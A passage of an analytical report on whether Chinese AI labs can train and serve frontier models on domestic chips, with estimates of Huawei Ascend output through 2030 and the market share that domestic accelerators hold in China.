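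Other models in the article are more specialised. GLM-Image, from the Beijing AI company Zhipu, generates pictures, and BitCPM-CANN, from ModelBest, belongs to a family of small language models. Such models can show that the software works from start to finish, but they don't test whether thousands of chips can stay synchronised for weeks.

iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition, makes a larger claim. In October 2026 it released Spark-X2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active for each token. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, a Global Times report, says that iFlytek used only domestic computing and runs the model on a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips. The company's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said it had overcome an efficiency problem in training models for long tasks on domestic chips.

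iFlytek says Spark-X2.6 is comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks. Liu added that it performs better in real use than its benchmark scores suggest, which is convenient for the company and difficult to check. Spark-X2.6 is about the size of V4-Flash, so even if iFlytek's account is accurate, it is not evidence about the largest models.

In November 2026, the state-owned carrier China Telecom released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. It pre-trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs using MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, according to Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*. The cluster is the right size for a frontier training run, but the model needs only about a third as much computation per token as V4-Pro, so training it was probably a much smaller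 job.

The researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C and speed up training, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). This makes the claim that the model was trained on Huawei chips more believable, since a company using Nvidia chips would have had little reason to adapt its model to the 910C. It also suggests a drawback of switching, because a lab that has to fit its model to the chip has less freedom to choose the design that would learn best.

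Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest model with public parameters trained entirely on Chinese technology. That seems to be wrong, because Meituan, a food-delivery company, had released the much larger LongCat-2.0 by July. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as V4-Pro. Meituan built it without Nvidia hardware, and it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which credits Huawei's chips.

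LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a frontier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a strong model to compare it with, and DeepSeek treated Gemini in its own report as the leading closed model on tests of knowledge. But a few coding benchmarks don't establish that LongCat-2.0 was as good overall. Its total size is also an imperfect guide to the difficulty of the training run, which depends more on the number of active parameters and training tokens. Only Meituan and its suppliers know for certain which chips were used to train it.

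Meituan, China Telecom and iFlytek are large companies, but none is usually counted among China's leading AI labs, which still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. The May claim looks more plausible in December than it did at the time, but it is still doubtful for the labs it was about.

Domestic chips haven't ended the labs' shortage of computing power either. In December the founder of MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, scored his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100. He said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

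### DeepSeek's live service on Ascend

DeepSeek had adapted V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips by the time it released the model. On the day of the release, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said its FlagOS software could run V4-Flash on more than eight types of AI chip, including those of Huawei's Chinese rivals Hygon and Moore Threads, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*.

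DeepSeek spent much of 2026 on software to make models run well on Chinese chips. On 30 September it published programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The tools cover matrix arithmetic, attention and communication between a model's experts, among other things. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that the companies complement each other because Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove them, while DeepSeek has strong models but can't buy enough computing power.

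Shan and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They consider Huawei's software mature, whereas Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. These views are partly compatible, because software that a gifted team has tuned for its own models can work very well for that team and still be hard for everyone else to use. DeepSeek's decision to publish its tools should make it easier for others.

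On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) identifies the chip as the 950DT. In DeepSeek's figures from two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and output then continued at about 138 tokens per second.

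A single user receives an answer at 138 tokens per second, so the chip's total output should be higher. 凤凰网's headline gives the single-user speed as the output of one chip.

The quick start depends heavily on caching, in which the service stores its computations for text it has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. On average, 97.2% of each request was already in the cache, leaving only about 2,760 new tokens to process. At full load, one chip processes 26,030 new tokens per second, so these take about 0.1 seconds. Without the cache, the whole request would take 3.8 seconds. Services on Nvidia chips also use caching, but users who submit long new documents would wait much longer for a response.

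DeepSeek estimates that each chip brings in about CNY118 ($18) per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip running around the clock would earn back the $20,000 that Epoch assumes a 950DT costs in about seven weeks. Electricity, networking, idle time and Huawei's recent price increase would lengthen that considerably. Even so, the estimate suggests that DeepSeek can make money on Ascend and isn't using it only to please Beijing.

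DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, and it hasn't said what share of its traffic it counts as "substantial". The figures also don't include results for the same service on Nvidia chips. Others should now be able to make that comparison, because the published code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its licence lets anyone use it. V4.1 Flash is built for efficiency, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

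The table rates the evidence for each model, starting with inference and ending with the largest pre-training claim.

| Model | Stage | Chip | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Live inference | Ascend 950DT | Good: operating figures and public code, but only two hours of data |
| DeepSeek-V4 | One technique for inference | Ascend and Nvidia | Good: DeepSeek's technical report, but one range of results for both platforms |
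| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Post-training without reinforcement learning | Ascend 910C | Good: detailed paper, but its stability test used V4-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Unspecified part of training | Ascend | Weak: Huawei's statement, with no detail |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training, which failed | Ascend | Fair: press reports |
| GLM-Image, BitCPM-CANN | Training of specialised or small models | Domestic chips | Fair: press reports of modest claims |
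| Spark-X2.6 | Training and inference | Domestic chips | Weak: company statements in state media |
| Xing4.1-Preview | Pre-training, medium size | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Fair: specific account and public parameters, but unverified hardware |
| LongCat-2.0 | Pre-training, frontier size | Huawei chips, reportedly | Fair for the model's ability, weak for the hardware |

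## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Together, those chips will have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output for the year will match about 23 million H100s. To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs processors, memory and a factory that can join them in one package, and memory is in the shortest supply in 2026.

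### Processors

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry, or contract chipmaker, with a 7 nm-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a version of that process called N+3.

Leading foundries print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. These can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. The extra steps take time and create more chances for error. SMIC is still making progress. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that a teardown of a phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process found denser circuits than before but much lower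 efficiency than foreign rivals achieve.

#### Why die size matters

A factory cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. At the defect rate in Epoch's phone-chip example, 70% of 137 mm² dies work. An Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm². Each covers as much area as 2.92 phone dies, and all of that area must be free of defects, so the chance that it works is 0.7^2.92, or about 35%. For the 910C's 665 mm² dies, the chance is 0.7^4.85, or about 18%.

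The table shows the output of a standard 300 mm wafer at these yields. The last column is the number of complete chips before packaging, with two dies in each Ascend.

| Chip | Die area | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 7 |

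The smaller dies give Huawei about 3.6 times as many chips per wafer. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs.

The 70% yield is illustrative, because SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate. Chipmakers can save some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part, so more of the large dies may be usable than the table shows.

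#### Capacity and time

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures SemiAnalysis calls conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years, to 100,000 a month. That implies a starting capacity of 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025.

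Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues say the company has spent more than $9 billion on chipmaking tools, and cite reports that its factories could together produce more than SMIC once they are running. Until then, Huawei depends on SMIC for its high-volume chips.

JPMorgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If so, a wafer that SMIC started on 15 May, the day customs listed the RTX 5090D V2, would become finished chips in mid-January 2027. The ban could therefore do almost nothing to raise Ascend output in 2026, however many orders it brought Huawei. The long cycle also slows improvement, because engineers wait months to see how a change affects the finished chip.

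#### Dies from TSMC

Many Ascend processors use dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, in violation of export controls. Epoch says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those chips needed roughly 2 million dies, and the dies made by TSMC could have covered nearly all of that. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Ascend production before then is therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can produce, and 2026 is the first year Huawei has had to rely mainly on Chinese-made processors.

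### Memory

To make a stack of high-bandwidth memory, a factory thins ordinary memory dies to a fraction of a millimetre, drills holes through them, fills the holes with copper connections and bonds the dies on top of one another. Each added layer increases the chance that the stack will fail. If each layer survived 95% of the time, for example, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks would.

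Huawei lists two versions of the 950DT, which seem to reflect this difficulty. One has 144 gigabytes of memory and the other has 96, with the same bandwidth. Epoch thinks the smaller version uses four eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, because Chinese factories are more likely to be able to make the shorter stacks in quantity.

#### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT could process about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, but used very little of this capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch, puts CXMT's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much HBM.

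CXMT is behind the schedule it had a year ago. In October 2025 it planned to start mass-producing HBM3, an older generation, in 2026, according to TechNode's *China's leading DRAM maker CXMT targets up to $42 billion valuation* (2025). The start date then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. By August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, which several Chinese chip designers were testing, and planning to expand production in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

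Details reported in October made the breakthrough look smaller. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. One of them said that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, and that in tests its memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT's HBM3E will also probably cost more than foreign versions.

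If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it could make 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same wafers. But SK Hynix and Samsung are improving too. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and both companies had moved on to HBM4 by 2026, according to The Investor. The Investor also cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November. It is therefore unclear where the memory in Huawei's 950DT comes from, since Huawei sells that memory under its own brand and doesn't name a supplier. DeepSeek was already serving users on the 950DT by 1 December. Epoch assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend, so HBM3 that CXMT started in July would have reached customers in December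 at the earliest. The first 950DTs probably used memory from small early batches or from abroad.

Huawei is also designing HBM and plans to present a design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A good design may improve speed or yield, but a factory still has to make and stack the memory dies.

#### Foreign stockpiles

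Chinese companies filled most of the gap with foreign memory. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. China's total stockpile reached 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

Since then Chinese companies have also bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much, according to Reuters. Patel and colleagues describe how two distributors attached Samsung's memory to chips that didn't work and sold the packages to China, presumably to buyers who wanted only the memory.

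#### Memory that isn't HBM

Huawei avoided the shortage in the 950PR by using slower memory, probably close to the LPDDR in phones. CXMT is much better at making this kind of memory. Its LPDDR5X runs at up to 10,667 megabits per second per connection, matching mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). At that speed, the 950PR would need about 1,200 data connections to reach its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. That is realistic for a large chip, since a single HBM3 stack has 1,024.

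### Packaging

In the last step, a packaging company mounts the two processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense copper wiring. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building lines to stack HBM for CXMT.

Failures at this stage waste parts that already work. Epoch assumes that 80% of packages succeed. To deliver 100,000 910Cs at that rate, Huawei has to assemble 125,000 and loses the 200,000 memory stacks in the 25,000 that fail. Better packaging would therefore also let Huawei make more 910Cs from the same supply of memory.

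Much less is publicly known about packaging capacity than about wafers or memory. Epoch's forecasts through 2028 assume that memory limits production, so if packaging turns out to be scarcer, Huawei will make fewer chips than forecast.

### What "mass production" of the 950PR means

Epoch says that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei sent out samples in January and expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. These reports can both be true because the production cycle is eight months, so a wafer that SMIC started in January would become finished chips in September.

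Huawei's target for 2026 was about 750,000 950PRs, an average of 62,500 a month. If each 950PR counts as half an H100, that is the computing power of about 375,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much computing power in about six days.

### The estimate for 2026

Epoch gets its figure of 1.5 million chips by calculating how many chips each source of memory can support. It converts them to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. The table uses rounded conversion rates of 0.5 for the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C.

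| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 280,000 | 224,000 |
| 910C | HBM smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 879,000 |

The total matches Epoch's 880,000. Smuggled and stockpiled foreign memory accounts for 44% of it, and Chinese HBM for only 14%.

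Nvidia should produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 times the computing power of an H100, compared with 0.6 times for Huawei's. Huawei's total computing output would therefore be 3.8% of Nvidia's. Across Epoch's ranges, the share is at most 6%.

The number of chips Huawei makes nearly doubled in 2026, but their total computing power rose by only about half, because most of the new chips are 950s. This assumes that a 910B is worth half a 910C, which puts the 805,000 chips that SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 at about 580,000 H100-equivalents.

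These figures cover Huawei alone. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under 5% of Nvidia's total.

#### The weakest assumptions

The largest item in the table, the 750,000 950PRs, is Huawei's own target. Epoch points out that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that report also reflects Huawei's plans, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the company met them.

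Epoch's stockpile estimate assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts about 122 million gigabytes for the chips Huawei had already made, including those it lost in packaging. That leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead, only about 24 million gigabytes would be left, enough for 150,000.

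Epoch acknowledges that smuggling is the most speculative part of its estimate. It treated unusually high sales in the two distributors' published revenues as smuggled HBM and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. If buyers paid three times that, which would fit the prices Reuters describes, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

The Chinese HBM figure depends heavily on timing. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026 and that wafers take five months to become chips. Together these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They are reasonable, but the delays to HBM3 suggest even the reduced figure may be too high. The estimate also assumes that all 950DTs have 96 gigabytes of memory. If they had 144 gigabytes each, the same supply would be enough for only two-thirds as many.

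Huawei's expected revenue is another reason to think Epoch's estimate may be too high. The company forecast about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September Huawei was quoting more than RMB 250,000 ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months. That implies an earlier price of at least about $25,000, at which 320,000 cards would bring in $8 billion. The remaining revenue would come to about $3,400 for each of the other 1.2 million chips, which seems far too little. Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own cloud service, delivering some 950DTs in 2027, or making fewer chips than Epoch estimates.

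None of this changes the comparison with Nvidia much. Huawei's output would be about 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's instead of 4%, if it made only 500,000 950PRs, had enough stockpiled memory for 150,000 910Cs, obtained no smuggled memory and got half the expected Chinese HBM. But that would halve the supply of Ascend computing power for Chinese customers.

### Whether memory or processors are the limit

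In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would soon limit Ascend production more than processors would. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for millions of chips, while CXMT would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If Huawei had enough memory for every die, they calculated, it could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not its controls on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

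Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, which 15 companies are competing for, is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis. At the illustrative defect rate and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei's 1.07 million 950s for 2026 would take about 4,400 wafers a month. The 430,000 910Cs would take another 6,300 if SMIC made all of their dies. Together they would need about 10,700, roughly a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. But if SMIC had only the 20,000 wafers a month that the Tom's Hardware report implies, Ascend would need more than half of them. Liang and Li could well be right in that case, because Huawei's phones and the other AI chip designers would have to share the rest.

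SMIC's financial results don't show how many AI chips it can make. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James, but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and SMIC shifted capacity to Chinese customers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Its co-chief executive attributed the strong sales to AI-related products, including power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. AI servers need many of these chips, but these chips are not accelerators.

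Other news from the autumn suggests that memory is limiting chip production. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM for the price increases at Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. They also said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise production. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. CXMT probably wouldn't start selling a product with a 20% yield if customers had a good alternative.

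Memory was therefore probably the tighter limit in 2026 for chips that need HBM. The 950PR doesn't need it, so its limit was more likely SMIC's output or the time it takes to finish each chip.

SemiAnalysis was right about the HBM shortage but probably overestimated how much it would limit Huawei's output. It expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei split its product into two versions and planned to use the slower memory in half of its 2026 output. Forecasts for 2030 could be wrong in the same way if they are based on Huawei's current chip designs.

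### Production to 2030

Huawei can't count on a stockpile of foreign memory after 2026, so its growth will depend mostly on Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% over this period, as Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others make more chips of their own.

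| Year | HBM supply | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Comparison with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | about 0.5% |
| 2026 | All sources, plus non-HBM memory | 0.88 million | 3.8% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030 | Optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

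The total computing power of the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM should grow about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, but remain a small fraction of Nvidia's. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips should do about 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times as large.

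Huawei compares better with Nvidia on work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as writing long answers. Measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch considers the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and smugglers reportedly charge much more than that.

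#### The optimistic case

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030. If it also raises HBM's share from 9% to more than 30%, its HBM capacity will grow about tenfold from the end of 2026. In its optimistic case, Epoch assumes that Chinese memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above one estimate of 1.4 million. If 30% of those wafers went to HBM, HBM capacity would be 18 times its level at the end of 2026.

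Epoch then assumes that Huawei puts all its HBM into the Ascend 980, a chip Huawei has not yet described. It assumes the 980 will have 384 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 16 petaflops in FP4, continuing the pattern of speed doubling with each generation. If the FP8 speed is half the FP4 speed, as on the 950, each chip is worth about four H100s, so the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents equal about 3 to 4.5 million chips.

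That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and more than half of Nvidia's worldwide output that year. Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia, but Chinese customers would have many times more domestic computing power than they do now.

Processors could become the limit again before then. SMIC should move from N+3 to N+4 and N+5 over the next five years, but N+4 fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area. If the rest of the 980's eightfold advantage over the 950 comes from additional silicon, each 980 will need about 6.7 times as much silicon as a 950. At the illustrative defect rate, 3 to 4.5 million chips would take about 66,000 to 99,000 wafers a month. That is most or all of the 100,000 SMIC is aiming for in the near term, though better yields or a more efficient design would considerably reduce the number needed. SMIC's reported goal for 2030 is 500,000 wafers a month,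 which would be more than enough.

#### Chinese tools

SMIC can expand without EUV machines, but it needs many more of the older ones. The Dutch company ASML can still sell one suitable model, the NXT:1980, to China, including to some SMIC factories, according to Patel and colleagues. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024.

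China is also building up its own companies that make chipmaking equipment. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei set up SiCarrier to copy foreign equipment, and the company raised $2.8 billion. Naura showed a machine for bonding layers of silicon in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers flat. Factories need both kinds of machine to stack memory and processors. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the most advanced foreign lithography machines until after 2030.

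An industry forecast also falls short of full independence. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced-node chips by 2035, five years after Epoch's optimistic case.

#### What would overturn the forecast

Relaxing US controls on HBM, as Beijing has asked Washington to do, would be the quickest way to raise Chinese output. SemiAnalysis's figure of 5 million 910Cs in 2026 gives a sense of the possible effect. Those chips would be equivalent to about 4 million H100s, more than four times what Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, though Huawei would also need enough packaging capacity.

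Huawei could also use less memory per chip. Epoch's estimate of 384 gigabytes for the Ascend 980 is little more than a guess. If each chip had 192 gigabytes, the same HBM would support twice as many chips, and the optimistic case would rise to 24 to 36 million H100-equivalents if SMIC could supply the processors. Nvidia is also considering less memory for its Rubin Ultra because HBM is scarce and expensive. New kinds of AI model that need less memory bandwidth would make chips with LPDDR more useful, although they would help Nvidia too.

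A Chinese EUV machine in volume production before 2030 would undermine the assumption that SMIC stays at 5 nm. A much faster rise in CXMT's yields would matter sooner. If its HBM3E yield is still 20% to 30% in late 2027, even Epoch's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2028 will look doubtful. A yield near SK Hynix's 70% would suggest that the estimate is too low.

The forecast could also be too high. If Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea matched American controls quickly, CXMT would find it harder to buy the tools to convert its factories to HBM. More of CXMT's memory might go to Alibaba, Cambricon and Huawei's other Chinese rivals than Epoch assumes. That would reduce the number of Ascends, but not necessarily the number of AI chips made in China.

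## How much of Chinese demand domestic chips supply

Chinese companies supplied between 47% and 66% of the data-centre AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. They probably met a smaller share of demand, because many buyers couldn't get all the chips they wanted. Domestic chips may have supplied between a quarter and three-fifths of the computing power that Chinese companies would have bought in 2026.

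### Why output and market share are poor measures

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That conclusion must rest on a very low estimate of Huawei's production, because on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase would give Huawei nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output. Chinese chipmakers also do not need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to meet demand in China.

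Market share has a different flaw, because it can rise even when domestic makers supply no more chips. Suppose Chinese companies want 1,000 chips and get 300 from domestic makers and 700 from Nvidia. Domestic makers have 30% of the market, and demand is fully met. If Nvidia's supply then falls to 200, the domestic share doubles to 60%, although domestic makers still supply 300 chips and buyers are 500 short.

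Similarly, in the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, and Huawei's increase made up for only about half of that. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as the year before, Huawei's 572,000 would have been about 23% of the market instead of 28%.

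### What the share estimates count

IDC puts total shipments for the half-year at 2.008 million, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese suppliers had 47% of them. Another 19% came from suppliers whose shares the press reports don't give. Some of these are Chinese and some may be foreign, so the domestic share is above 47% and could be as high as 66%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gives a figure within that range.

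TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, puts the domestic share higher. In June it forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon would have 56%, and chips that internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23%.

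The two firms' estimates are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had 34% of the market in the first half, its share would have to fall to about 8% in the second half to average 21% over the year, assuming equal market volumes in both halves. The firms more likely count different things, since one server can hold several accelerators and the firms may treat chips from unofficial channels differently.

The lowest estimate comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence survey, in which executives said that 30% of their budgets for AI accelerators went to domestic products and that this would rise to 46% over the following year (Gao 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). The survey covered only 60 people, at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so it is a better guide to ordinary businesses than to the internet companies that buy most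 of the chips.

| Research firm | Period | What it counts | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Data-centre accelerators shipped | 47–66% |
| TrendForce | 2025 | AI server market | 66% |
| TrendForce | 2026 (forecast) | AI server market | 79% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Mid-2026 | Accelerator budgets of 60 executives | 30% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Following 12 months (plans) | Accelerator budgets of 60 executives | 46% |

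None of these shares measures computing power. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Washington doesn't allow in China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, and if all were B300s, about 1.5 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips have the computing power of at most about 460,000 H100s, so Huawei could have supplied several times as much computing power as Nvidia or less than a third as much.

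### Huawei's sales

In September Huawei's Xu Zhijun claimed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data and conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) notes that Huawei didn't disclose the shares or how it calculated them.

IDC put Nvidia about 100,000 chips ahead in the first half, but Xu may still be right about lawful sales by the time he spoke. According to 虎嗅网, licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, which is less than $890 million. Huawei forecast about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia told investors that it would struggle to find a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve, and it left Chinese data-centre computing out of its next revenue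 forecast.

The $12 billion would be 60% more than in 2025, according to ServerNews, which implies about $7.5 billion that year. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, which cites Reuters, reported in September that a 950PR card cost about CNY60,000 ($8,900) and a 910C card about CNY90,000 ($13,400) at the start of 2026. At those prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch's production estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion, which helps explain the forecast.

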